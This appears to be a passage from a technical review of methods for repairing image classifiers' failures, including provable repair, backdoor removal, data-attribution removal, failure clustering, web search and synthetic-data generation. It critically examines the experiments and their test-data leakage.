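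This version requires a network built from straight-line pieces, such as ReLUs, whereas the version for single pictures also works with smooth activation functions. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the dimension of the region, so in practice Sotoudeh and Thakur use lines and flat two-dimensional slices. A line covers only one direction in the 784-dimensional space of digit pictures, so another person's 7 in the same fog is almost certainly not on it.

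### The image experiments

Sotoudeh and Thakur use two measures besides accuracy on the repair set. Drawdown is the accuracy the network loses on inputs unlike those in the repair set, and generalisation is the accuracy it gains on similar inputs outside the repair set. Both are net changes, so gains on some inputs can hide regressions on others, as they can with clean accuracy.

Their first experiment used SqueezeNet, a compact ImageNet classifier, cut down to nine classes. The network was 93.6% accurate on ordinary validation pictures but 18.6% on 752 natural adversarial examples, which are unmodified photographs that ImageNet networks commonly get wrong. The repair sets contained 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of these photographs, including some that the network already got right.

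Provable repair had a drawdown of 1.1 to 5.3 points. Fine-tuning all the weights also classified every repair picture correctly, but its drawdown was 8.2 to 15.4 points. With all 752 photographs, the best provable repair took about eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took well over an hour. Of the ten layers tested, provable repair found a repair in seven, proved that none was possible in two, and ran out of time on one.

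The comparison somewhat favors provable repair. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on each layer and reported the layer with the lowest drawdown, measured on the same 500 or so validation pictures, while fine-tuning had two settings to choose from. Still, fine-tuning had higher drawdown for every size of repair set. Provable repairs of later layers also consistently did less damage than those of earlier ones, so one could probably choose a sensible layer in advance.

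A more serious gap is that this experiment includes no unseen failures. Sotoudeh and Thakur explain that natural adversarial examples have no common feature for a repair to generalise from. Results from their modified version of fine-tuning give a hint of how a repair would have done on unseen failures. This version changed one layer, penalised large changes, and stopped when accuracy began to fall on a held-out quarter of the repair set. With all 752 photographs, it reached at most 19.4% on the repair set, barely above the starting point. Apparently, learning from some of these photographs soon stopped helping with the others. A linear program can still satisfy all 752, but that may be closer to memorising exceptions than to repairing a failure pattern.

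The second experiment had a clear failure pattern. A small digit classifier was 96.5% accurate on clean test pictures and 19.5% accurate on 10,000 foggy ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it with lines from clear to foggy digits, and gave fine-tuning as many random points from those lines as there were key points. Each cell below shows generalisation first and drawdown second, in percentage points:

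| Lines in repair set | Provable repair, second layer | Provable repair, third layer | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.7 / 1.3 | 32.1 / 5.7 | 4.2 / 56.0 | 27.5 / 8.3 |
| 25 | 35.5 / 1.8 | 38.3 / 5.5 | 22.4 / 36.5 | 51.0 / 3.8 |
| 50 | 38.3 / 2.6 | 44.5 / 5.9 | −8.2 / 85.2 | 55.8 / 4.7 |
| 100 | 42.9 / 2.4 | 46.0 / 5.9 | 37.7 / 31.4 | 60.0 / 3.2 |

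Fine-tuning performed better than Sotoudeh and Thakur's conclusion suggests. They say it sometimes generalises slightly better than provable repair, but with more drawdown. With 100 lines and the lower learning rate, fine-tuning gained 60.0 points on foggy digits, compared with 42.9 for second-layer repair and 46.0 for third-layer repair. Its drawdown was less than a point worse than second-layer repair's and better than third-layer repair's. The accuracy identity implies that fine-tuning corrected at least 75% of the foggy failures, and second-layer repair at least 53%.

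Provable repair looks best when there are few examples. With ten lines, it beat both versions of fine-tuning on both measures. It also has no learning rate to set, while fine-tuning can fail badly at a poorly chosen rate. In the table, fine-tuning at the higher rate with 50 lines never finished and left the network's accuracy near chance. But an operator with a few spare images of foggy digits could easily have noticed this and lowered the rate.

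In a third experiment, on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, success on the repair set was only loosely related to success elsewhere. Provable repair made the network satisfy the safety rule on all ten chosen slices of the input space. Outside those slices, it corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. The modified fine-tuning got at least 10 of its sampled repair points wrong, compared with 3 for the original network. Yet when it changed either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 outside violations, with a drawdown below 1%.

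### Later guarantees, and a search without one

Keeping two copies of a network is awkward because ordinary software is designed for one. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) keep the original architecture in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They report better efficiency, scalability and generalisation than the two-copy method and REASSURE (*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, 2021). In *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, Tao and Thakur (2024) edit CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet classifiers for local robustness, meaning that small changes to a chosen picture can't change the answer. New photographs of foggy roads are unlikely to be close enough to a chosen picture for this guarantee to cover them.

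Recent work on fairness also reports generalisation separately from the guarantee. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) repair networks that discriminate between individuals, and report generalisation of up to 95.93% on full datasets and up to 93.16% on the entire input space. Those figures are encouraging, but a sensitive attribute such as gender is an explicit input that a method can vary at will, which is not true of fog in an image.

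Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, give up the guarantee, arguing that provable methods often struggle to scale to larger networks. Their method, SHARPEN, is closer to Arachne in that it first finds suspicious neurons and then searches for new weights:

1. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the wrong answer using Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's result among its members according to what each one adds. Exact values would take far too long to compute, so SHARPEN uses a fast approximation.
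2. It compares these contributions between a faulty network and a clean one, and selects the layers, then the neurons, where they differ most.
3. It samples many sets of changes to the selected neurons' weights and scores each set on how well it removes the fault, preserves accuracy and keeps the changes small. It then samples the next batch around the best ones, learning which weights should change together.

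Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. For example, a small block of pixels might make the network answer "airplane" whatever the picture shows. They used 1,000 test pictures for each repair and measured the result on the rest. On a CIFAR-10 network with a pixel-block trigger, SHARPEN cut the attack's success rate by 99% and accuracy by 0.6%. Changing random neurons instead of the suspicious ones cut the success rate by only 0.5%.

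SHARPEN's results against the provable method of Tao and colleagues are more mixed than the averages suggest. On a traffic-sign network attacked with adversarial noise (tiny pixel changes designed to cause mistakes), the provable repair reduced accuracy by 34% and SHARPEN reduced it by 0.4%. SHARPEN was also about eight times faster on average at removing backdoors. But on VGG16, the largest network tested, the provable repair preserved accuracy better when removing two of the three backdoors, and SHARPEN reduced accuracy by 11.3% when removing one of them. The provable repair's guarantee didn't cover new pictures with the same trigger, and 11% to 19% of those still fooled the repaired VGG16.

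None of these tests involves natural failures, and it isn't obvious how SHARPEN would handle them. In the backdoor tests, the clean network is the model before the attack, but a classifier that has always failed in fog has no earlier version without the failure to compare it with. Backdoor failures are also unusually uniform, because a single trigger causes all of them.

### Which training pictures caused the failures?

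Tanno and colleagues instead look for the source of the failures in the training data. They assume that the main cause is harmful examples, such as pictures with wrong labels. If so, removing the influence of those examples should correct the collected failures and similar future ones. Their method uses the collected failures only to identify the harmful examples, so the repaired network never trains on the failures directly.

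Let D be the training data, F the collected failures and C a group of suspects within D. Tanno and colleagues measure the harm C does by how much better the model would predict the failures without it:

r(C) = log p(F | D without C) − log p(F | D)

Here p(F | D) is the probability that a model trained on D gives to the correct labels of the failures, averaged over all the weights that the training data make plausible. Calculating r(C) directly would require a new model for every possible group of suspects. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. Removing C from the data divides the plausibility of each set of weights θ by p(C | θ), and adding F multiplies it by p(F | θ). Putting these together gives an exact result:

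r(C) = log E_after[1 / p(C | θ)] − log E_before[1 / p(C | θ)]

E_before averages over the weights that are plausible given D alone, and E_after averages over those that are plausible given both D and F. The formula doesn't require a model trained without C, so one update on the failures is enough to assess every group.

There are still far too many groups to check. Tanno and colleagues therefore replace log E[1/p] with −E[log p], which is a good approximation when log p varies little among the plausible weights. If the examples are independent, log p(C | θ) is a sum over the examples in C, so each training example z gets a score of its own:

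score(z) = E_before[log p(z | θ)] − E_after[log p(z | θ)]

In practice, the score compares just two sets of weights, those of the deployed network and those obtained by fine-tuning it on the failures with elastic weight consolidation. A training picture's score is the rise in its loss from the first set to the second. Suppose a training picture of a cat has the wrong label "dog", and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. If fine-tuning on misclassified cats lowers this to 0.3, the score is log(0.9/0.3), about 1.1. The score is positive because the wrong label conflicts with what the network learns from the failures. A picture that agrees with the failures gets a negative score.

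### Erasing the culprits

The simplest way to erase the high scorers is to continue training on the remaining data. Tanno and colleagues also derive a method that needs only the culprits and the Fisher information. It maximises

−log p(C | θ) − (N/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where N is the number of training examples and the second term is the penalty from elastic weight consolidation. The first term raises the loss on the culprits, the reverse of normal training. Unlike a normal loss, it has no natural end point, because the network can always become more wrong about a picture. Tanno and colleagues therefore stop when accuracy on the collected failures stops improving.

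They tested both steps on CIFAR-10 and on a set of 3,000 handwritten digits. They split the misclassified test pictures in half, used one half to find the harmful training examples, and held out the other. They also measured accuracy separately on the test pictures the original model had classified correctly. Any drop in that accuracy comes entirely from regressions, so this is a stricter check than drawdown.

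In the first test they switched some labels between similar classes, such as 1 and 7 or cats and dogs. Their score found the wrong labels sooner than two earlier methods for tracing the influence of training examples. Removing the high-scoring examples also gave the largest gain on held-out failures, without reducing accuracy on the other test pictures. On the digits, removing about 1,000 examples worked better than removing only those with switched labels, so some pictures with unswitched labels must have been harmful too. About 20 collected failures were enough to do better than removing only the examples with switched labels.

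Tanno and colleagues also added random noise to 30% of the training pictures in four classes, about 12% of the whole training set. The score did not pick out most of the noisy pictures. Removing the pictures it did pick out still gave the best repair, while removing all the noisy ones corrected few failures. Many of the chosen pictures were ambiguous examples from other classes, such as badly written digits and close-ups of vehicles. Tanno and colleagues suggest that the noise had left the four classes short of clean examples, and that removing pictures from the other classes restored the balance.

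That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, "harmful" is an odd word for these pictures. The method removed 1,000 of the 3,000 digits and 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, far more than the number of noisy pictures. An operator who saw the list might reasonably prefer to collect more pictures of the four classes. Adversarial noise did more harm. Most of the influence methods detected the pictures with adversarial noise better than chance. Removing all of those pictures clearly helped, though for most methods, removing the pictures the method selected helped more.

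In the experiments with switched labels, Tanno and colleagues also compared removal with fine-tuning on the collected failures. Fine-tuning corrected more held-out failures, even with a penalty on moving the weights. But accuracy on the pictures the model had originally got right was 6% lower than with removal on the digits and 21% lower on CIFAR-10. Combining the two methods gave the best balance. The results, which Tanno and colleagues call preliminary, fit the forgetting seen in other experiments. They suggest that an operator with access to the training data should at least check it for wrong labels before fine-tuning on the failures.

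### When no training picture is to blame

All these experiments used training data with planted faults, so the method's main assumption was true by design. It is false for the cat and dog classifier, whose training pictures were all clear and correctly labelled. The classifier fails on hazy cats because its training data included no hazy pictures, and deleting data cannot add them.

The score would still flag some training examples as suspect. Fine-tuning on hazy cats mostly raises the haze weight, which has no effect on clear pictures, but it also raises the constant b a little. This makes the classifier slightly less confident about every clear dog, so each one gets a small positive score. The basic version of the method treats every example with a positive score as a cause of failure. Erasing the dogs would push the classifier towards "cat" and might correct the hazy cats, but only by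 making "cat" a more likely answer to any picture. Before deleting anything, an operator should check whether something is actually wrong with the highest-scoring examples.

Removal also requires the original training data, at least to calculate the scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that this data may be private, deleted under privacy rules, or lost, which is one reason they designed a repair that doesn't use it.

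Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Retaining Beneficial Information from Detrimental Data for Neural Network Repair*, object to completely erasing suspect examples. The score may flag a good example by mistake, and even a harmful one can contain useful information. For instance, an image of a cat labeled "dog" still shows what a cat looks like. Their method uses a set of clean examples to identify the harmful data, separates out the useful information in it, and uses that information to improve the model.

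Huang and colleagues report that their method beats the baselines at finding harmful data and correcting failures. The difference matters most when harmful examples are hard to identify and many of the examples flagged as harmful are good. In those cases their method still improved the model, while the baselines made it worse by erasing useful information. This is hard to reconcile with Tanno and colleagues' noise experiment, where deleting thousands of uncorrupted pictures helped. Deletion may have helped there because it happened to correct a class imbalance, which an operator can't count on. Huang and colleagues' approach seems safer for data with an unknown mix of faults, provided the operator has a set of examples that really are clean.

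## Tests on natural photographs and distinct failure types

Unlike simulated failures, failures on natural photographs don't come with a known cause, so someone has to sort them into groups. A bad grouping can spoil a repair or hide the fact that it didn't work.

### Testing a repair within and across failure types

Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues (2021), in *A Principled Approach to Failure Analysis and Model Repairment*, propose a way to test the grouping of failures and the repair together. They sort a network's failures into types and split each type into a training part and a test part. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each type and measure each copy's accuracy on the test part of every type. The original network got all these pictures wrong, so accuracy equals the repair rate.

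Two numbers summarise the result for each type:

learnability = accuracy on unseen failures of that type

independence = learnability − average accuracy on the other types

| Unseen failures of the same type | Failures of other types | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Many corrected | Few corrected | The type is a distinct failure pattern, and the repair carries over within it |
| Many corrected | Many corrected | The types share a cause, or the repair improved the network in general |
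| Few corrected | Few corrected | The network memorised the repair set, or the type mixes several causes |

A network can also score well by giving every picture the same answer, as the cat and dog classifier eventually did. Henn and colleagues therefore train on equal proportions of failures and pictures the network previously classified correctly, and stop if accuracy on the latter drops below 90%.

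High independence shows only that the grouping separates failures that need different corrections. A repair that also corrects other types is more useful to an operator. When Yu and colleagues repaired AllConvNets for one corruption, the networks improved about as much on the others, so the 15 standard corruptions would score low on independence for that network, even though fog and noise look different to a person.

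Henn and colleagues tried this on two medical tasks. One network classified small pictures of colorectal tissue as benign or malignant, and the other located catheters in ultrasound images of pigs' hearts. They compared two automatic methods of grouping failures with grouping by people. Feature clustering groups failures that produce similar internal features, and gradient clustering groups failures that would require similar weight changes to correct.

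| Grouping | Tissue, learnability | Tissue, independence | Catheters, learnability | Catheters, independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| False positives and false negatives | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Tissue type or image type, labelled by people | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Feature clustering | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Gradient clustering | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

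Gradient clustering did at least as well as the human labels on both tasks. It also found a group of catheters close to the ultrasound probe, which clinicians already knew to be difficult.

The row for false positives and false negatives shows how the measure can mislead. On the tissue task, independence equals learnability, so the copies repaired on one kind of error corrected essentially none of the other kind. With only two classes, all false positives have the same correct answer, and a repair may do little more than make the classifier favour that answer. Most of the gradient clusters also contain mainly one kind of error, so some of their independence probably has the same source. But favouring "malignant" can't explain why two of those clusters were still fairly independent, since both consist of missed cancers in the same tissue type, one with darker and smoother pictures than the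 other.

The next table shows how several repairs affected the failures, the previously correct answers, and accuracy on the whole test set. The share of failures corrected is an average over the failure types found by gradient clustering. In the last row, it covers only the type that each copy trained on.

| Training pictures | Tissue: failures corrected | Tissue: correct answers kept | Tissue: overall accuracy | Catheters: failures corrected | Catheters: correct answers kept | Catheters: overall accuracy |
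|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0% | 100% | 91% | 0% | 100% | 59% |
| All failures | 74% | 19% | 24% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| All failures, with elastic weight consolidation | 70% | 27% | 30% | 59% | 51% | 56% |
| All failures and correct pictures | 62% | 90% | 88% | 61% | 86% | 78% |
| One type and correct pictures | 92% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 73% | 64% |

Training on one failure type at a time corrected far more failures of that type than training on all types together. Henn and colleagues suggest that the types conflict during fine-tuning. If so, an operator should start with the failures that matter most.

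Fine-tuning on all the tissue failures and nothing else left only 19% of the previously correct predictions intact, well below the 50% expected from guessing. With two classes, the correct label for every failure is the opposite of the network's prediction, so fine-tuning only on failures trains the network to reverse its predictions.

Every repair lowered overall accuracy on the tissue task, including the ones that kept about 90% of the correct answers. The original network was wrong on only 9% of the pictures, so losing a tenth of the correct answers lowers accuracy even if every failure is corrected. Henn and colleagues count a method as retaining its old performance if it keeps 85% of the correct answers, but the other 15% amounts to almost 14 points of accuracy on this task. On the catheter task, where the original network was wrong on 41% of the pictures, training on all failures and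 correct pictures corrected about the same share of failures as on the tissue task but raised overall accuracy by 19 points.

### HUDD selects new pictures that resemble old failures

Henn and colleagues need enough failures of each type to train on. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, use the groups to decide which new pictures are worth labelling. They developed their method, HUDD, with IEE, a company that makes sensors for cars, such as cameras that check where a driver is looking. It works as follows:

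1. For each failure in the test set, HUDD computes heatmaps of the network's internal layers. A heatmap shows how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. To get one, HUDD starts from the output and divides its score among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn.
2. It groups failures with similar heatmaps, starting with each failure on its own and repeatedly merging groups. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest groups.
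3. It runs the network on a pool of new, unlabelled pictures and selects those whose heatmaps are closest to a known failure. Each group has a quota in proportion to its size.
4. Engineers label the selected pictures. HUDD duplicates some of them so that rare causes count as much as common ones, then fine-tunes the network on these pictures and the original training set.

The groups are useful even without a repair, because an engineer can look at five pictures from each group instead of at every failure. Fahmy and colleagues checked some of the groups against the simulator settings that produced the pictures. For a network that recognises head positions, 15 of 17 groups matched a plausible cause. The other two contained faces with visible white teeth, which the training pictures lacked. For a network that detects closed eyes, only 8 of 14 groups matched.

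One group of the gaze network's failures contained eyes looking straight ahead. The network's eight classes covered only directions such as top left and bottom centre, so none was correct for these images. Fine-tuning can't correct such failures, however many an operator collects, unless someone first adds the missing class.

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two ways of using the same number of randomly selected pictures. One used only those that the network misclassified, and the other used all of them. These are the average accuracies on the whole test set over ten runs:

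| Network | Pictures | Before | Random, misclassified only | Random, all | HUDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | Simulated | 95.95% | 95.77% | 95.80% | 96.23% |
| Closed eyes | Simulated | 88.03% | 91.65% | 92.33% | 94.41% |
| Head position | Simulated | 44.07% | 66.73% | 66.30% | 68.13% |
| Face landmarks | Simulated | 44.99% | 72.02% | 73.83% | 75.23% |
| Traffic signs | Real | 81.65% | 92.63% | 92.73% | 93.03% |
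| Eyeglasses | Real | 84.12% | 96.63% | 96.67% | 97.04% |

HUDD performed best in every test, but on real photographs it led by less than half a point. Random selection produced almost all of the same improvement on those photographs.

Much of the gain may have come from further training, as with DeepRepair. The eyeglasses network gained 12.5 points when 258 random pictures were added to its training set of 7,916. It had classified only 84% of its own training pictures correctly, so more training on those alone might have produced most of the gain. Fahmy and colleagues didn't include that control.

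HUDD's small lead may also be overstated, because the failures that guided its selection of new images came from the same test set used to measure the result. HUDD never trained on those test images, but it selected new ones that resembled them, which the random methods didn't do. The overall accuracies also don't show whether each group of failures shrank. A follow-up, *Black Box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs*, groups failures without access to the network's internals, which would suit operators who bought their classifier from someone else.

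### AdaVision searches the web for failures

HUDD can only use failures already in the test set, and good classifiers make few errors there. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 pictures per class, so a network that is 90% accurate on bananas gets five wrong, too few to sort into groups. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022), Gao, Ilharco and colleagues therefore have people look for failures in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images.

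A person using the tool AdaVision types a description such as "banana on kitchen countertop". CLIP finds matching photographs, the classifier under test labels them, and the person marks some of the labels as right or wrong. The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked photographs, with priority given to mistakes the classifier made with high confidence, so the results move towards photographs the classifier mislabels. The language model GPT-3 suggests further descriptions to try.

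Participants in a 40-person study found almost twice as many failures this way as with a plain search. For instance, they found that ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, tended to label pictures of kitchen countertops "microwave" even when there was no microwave in the picture.

Gao and colleagues also tested the groups before any repair. If a description captures a real failure pattern, new photographs that match it should produce many failures. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of new photographs from AdaVision's groups. For groups from DOMINO, a method that clusters and describes failures automatically, the rate was 7% to 9%, even after the researchers removed nonsensical descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

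For the repair, Gao and colleagues took 20 photographs from each of 30 groups, covering six classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. They fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on these at a low learning rate for five steps, in batches of 16. If each step was a single batch, the fine-tuning used at most 80 of the 600 photographs. They trained a comparison network on 600 ordinary web photographs of the same six classes.

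| Test pictures | Before | After ordinary photographs | After AdaVision photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same groups, unseen LAION-5B photographs | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Same groups, photographs from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| Other failure groups in the six classes | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| Control groups from other classes | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
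| Five other test sets, the six classes | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |
| Five other test sets, all classes | 77.7% | 78.0% | 78.2% |

Accuracy rose by 18.6 points on unseen photographs from the same groups and by 13.9 points on photographs from Google. These test photographs include many that the original network got right, so the gains already account for any of those that the repaired network gets wrong. On the LAION-5B photographs, the repair must have corrected at least 68% of the original failures.

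However, training on ordinary photographs of the six classes produced a gain of 9.9 points, more than half of the total. Training on the failure groups added another 8.7 points, and 7.7 on the Google photographs. I take these as better estimates of how much the search for failures helped. They are still substantial, and nearly all of the advantage carries over to the new source.

The control groups make this experiment more convincing than most. Every photograph in the group "banana on kitchen countertop" has the label "banana", so the network could have learned that countertops mean bananas, just as the cat and dog classifier learned that haze means cats. To check for this, Gao and colleagues assembled 19 groups that share the setting but not the class, such as microwaves in kitchens and witches with cauldrons. These groups serve the same purpose as the hazy dogs. After the repair, accuracy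 on them was 91.9% in the main results and 91.2% in the appendix, barely different from before the repair in either case. The repair clearly didn't produce shortcuts everywhere, though an average over 19 groups could hide a loss in one or two.

The repair also raised accuracy by 13.7 points on failure groups that it hadn't targeted, such as lemons with smiley faces drawn on them and brooms used in curling. By Henn and colleagues' standard, the groups are therefore not very independent. The network may have learned something general about unusual lemons and brooms, or it may have become more likely to answer with one of the six classes. Accuracy on the control groups held steady, so a large shift toward those six classes is unlikely.

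The five other test sets are independent collections: a newly gathered version of ImageNet's test set, sketches, artistic renderings, natural adversarial examples, and objects photographed in unusual positions. For the six classes, fine-tuning on collected failures raised accuracy most on the natural adversarial examples, from 65.6% to 76.8%, compared with 71.2% after fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. On the new version of ImageNet's test set, fine-tuning on ordinary photographs did better, at 71.7% against 69.4%. Fine-tuning on collected failures seems to help mainly with unusual pictures.

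Gao and colleagues tested six classes and a single round of repair, and they warn that smaller networks may forget more. LAION-5B is also a poor source of medical or satellite images. *Data-Centric Debugging* (2022) takes a similar approach but starts from known failures and automatically retrieves web images that look like them. It did 9.45% better on held-out failures than baselines that also preserved ordinary test accuracy.

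### SafeFix generates the missing pictures

Some failing groups are so rare that even a web search may not find enough good examples. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates examples instead. First, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, proposes attributes such as hair colour. A second model then records these attributes for every picture. SafeFix flags an attribute value as a "rare-case bug" if less than 5% of the validation pictures have it and the classifier's accuracy on those pictures is at least one point below average.

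A diffusion model then edits training pictures to have the flagged attributes. It follows the outlines in the original picture, which keeps the shapes roughly the same, and the edited picture keeps its original label. Another vision-language model checks that the attributes have changed and the label still applies, because the diffusion model sometimes gets the edit wrong. For example, it once turned the background red instead of the hair. About 70% to 80% of the edited pictures pass this check. Xu and colleagues add these to the training set and retrain the classifier, which is a fuller retraining than the fine-tuning in AdaVision.

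They tested SafeFix on CelebA, where the task was to recognise whether a person is wearing lipstick, and on ImageNet10, a set of ten ImageNet classes such as backpacks and desks. HiBug, the main comparison, generates pictures from written descriptions without using an original picture or a filter. The table gives accuracy on the whole validation set after adding 1,000 pictures for CelebA or 100 for ImageNet10:

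| Dataset and network | Before | HiBug | SafeFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 90.68% | 90.93% | 91.69% |
| CelebA, vision transformer | 85.07% | 87.60% | 87.65% |
| CelebA, CLIP | 89.85% | 90.03% | 90.72% |
| ImageNet10, ResNet-18 | 71.81% | 73.27% | 74.08% |
| ImageNet10, vision transformer | 97.46% | 97.45% | 98.01% |
| ImageNet10, CLIP | 93.73% | 93.35% | 94.25% |

SafeFix improved every network, but mostly by about one point or less. Adding more pictures hardly helped. With 10,000 instead of 1,000, ResNet-18 reached 91.71% on CelebA. The vision transformer's ImageNet10 results are suspiciously high for a network trained on only 10,400 pictures. It may have started from weights already trained on ImageNet, possibly including the validation pictures.

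Xu and colleagues argue that the gains are concentrated in the targeted groups. On ImageNet10, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink objects and from 65.85% to 75.61% on fabric textures, both of which they targeted. It didn't change on pictures with rocks in the background, which they hadn't targeted.

But these groups are small. Only a group of 103 pictures fits both the percentages for pink objects and the 5% limit, so the repaired network got 77 of them right instead of 72. For fabric, the gain is at most 12 pictures. Over the whole validation set of 2,600, the network got about 59 more pictures right. At least 42 of those must have been neither pink nor fabric, so most of the improvement was general.

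The results for red hair on CelebA are similar. After Xu and colleagues added 10,000 generated pictures, ResNet-18 correctly classified 567 of 621 red-haired people, up from 559. This gain of 1.3 percentage points was only slightly larger than the overall gain of about one point, or 206 pictures out of 20,000.

An experiment with CLIP gives better evidence for targeting. Yellow hair met both conditions for a bug in that network. Red hair was also rare, but the network's accuracy on it was not low enough to qualify. Adding yellow-haired pictures raised accuracy on yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired pictures lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that one should diagnose a network before generating pictures for it.

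Xu and colleagues also count the remaining bugs, which fell from 10 to 4 on CelebA and from 13 to 7 on ImageNet10. I don't put much weight on these counts. For a group of about 100 pictures, chance can easily move measured accuracy by four or five points, yet SafeFix flags a group that is one point below average. Some flagged groups probably scored low by chance, and their scores would tend to recover after any retraining. A fresh validation set would have shown how many bugs were real, but Xu and colleagues used the same one to find the bugs and score the repair.

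The most serious limit SafeFix acknowledges is that its diffusion model and filter have biases of their own. If the model is bad at depicting a group of people and the filter is bad at recognising them, the repair could make the classifier worse for that group. SafeFix also can't repair a failure whose cause is missing from its fixed list of attributes. The generated pictures can contain visible flaws, and making and checking them takes a lot of computation.

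### Newer ways to find groups and make pictures

Several newer methods are designed to find better groups. *HiBug2* (2025) searches combinations of attributes more efficiently and collects real pictures from the web instead of generating them. *GH-ESD* (2025), from researchers at Apple, has a language model propose reasons for failures, including relations between objects, and then tests those reasons statistically. Such reasons could help with failures that a list of colours and textures can't describe.

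*CB-SLICE* (2026) applies to classifiers that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a class. A systematic mistake in such a classifier must start with the predicted concepts, so the method can explain a group of failures by pointing to those concepts. An ordinary network has no such intermediate step, so a description of its failures may fit the pictures without giving the real cause.

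*Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapts a diffusion model to about 50 real pictures of a rare class, in industrial inspection and medical imaging. This could suit a clinic or factory whose pictures look nothing like those on the web. However, the method uses every generated picture without checking it, and SafeFix's results suggest that this carries some risk.

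### New sources, new places and later dates

An operator needs a repair to work on next month's pictures, which may come from another camera or another town. Henn and colleagues' tests differ from this situation because each one splits a single collection into training and test parts. For example, ultrasound images of the same animal can look very similar. If the split put images of one animal in both parts, the catheter results would overstate how well the repair works on a new animal.

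HUDD's test on new faces comes closer. For the head position and landmark networks, Fahmy and colleagues used six faces for the original training, two others for the repair and another for the test. The repaired networks gained 24 and 30 points on this new face. But the faces were computer models, and random selection gained almost as much. For traffic signs and eyeglasses, all the pictures came from the original datasets.

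AdaVision has the best test on a new source, but LAION-5B and Google both supply photographs that people chose to put online, and Gao and colleagues searched both for the same groups. A camera fixed above a supermarket checkout, by contrast, would record bananas that are blurred, half hidden or in plastic bags. The five other test sets partly make up for this, since other researchers collected them for other purposes. SafeFix's test is the furthest from real use because it evaluated repairs on the same pictures that had revealed the bugs.

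None of these four experiments tests a repair on pictures from a later date. Conditions change over time, so a repair fitted to winter's failures may not help with those that appear in summer. Operators who keep dated pictures can test this by repairing the network with failures collected up to a certain day, then comparing the old and new networks on a random sample of all the pictures that arrive afterwards.

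## Independent comparison of repair methods under one protocol

Most of the experiments so far were run by the people who designed the method being tested. They chose the data, the network and the measures, and several of their baselines looked weak. A study by You et al. retested 16 repair methods on the same five datasets with the same measures, running each method three times on each dataset.

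Their literature search had turned up 36 methods for correcting wrong predictions. They excluded one for its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them, so more than half of the field dropped out before the comparison began. Provable repair and PatchNAS are among the absentees. The remaining 16 form three groups:

- Six retrain or fine-tune the whole network: Apricot, Editable Training, FSGMix, DeepRepair, HUDD and HybridRepair, which selects new pictures to label where the training data is sparse.
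- Two work on layers: 3M-DNN, which uses a verification program to search for the smallest sufficient change, and REASSURE, which attaches small patches that act only around the failures.
- Eight change the weights of selected neurons. Arachne and NeuRecover belong here, along with CARE, I-REPAIR, DISTRREP, GenMuNN, VERE and INNER.

### Keeping test data out of the repair

You et al. criticize some earlier papers, including those on FSGMix and DeepRepair, for repairing networks with part of the test set or using the test set as a validation set. Both practices leak test data into the repair. In the first case, the network trains on images that should be reserved for evaluating it. In the second, the experimenters use test scores to choose which version of the network to keep, although the network never trains on the test images.

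The second kind of leak, choosing a version of the repaired network by its test score, inflates that score. Suppose a repair produces 20 equally good versions, and chance moves their test scores by a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest score will be about 0.56 points too high on average, which is at least as large as many of the gains in this field.

Zhang and Chan (2021) had similarly complained in *Plum* that existing techniques take the model with the highest test accuracy as the repaired one, and that most experiments treat the validation set as the test set. Their own method for choosing among repair strategies, Plum, also uses validation accuracy, but its last step still returns the candidate that scored highest on the test data. Some of its reported average gain of 2.49% in CIFAR-10 accuracy may therefore be luck.

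You et al. split each dataset into four parts. They used the validation data to choose which repaired version to keep and the test data only at the end.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before repair | Training | Validation | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 97.90% | 54,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| UTKFace | FaceNet | 90.33% | 17,778 | 1,975 | 1,976 | 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 86.22% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
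| CIFAR-10S | ResNet-18 | 65.54% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
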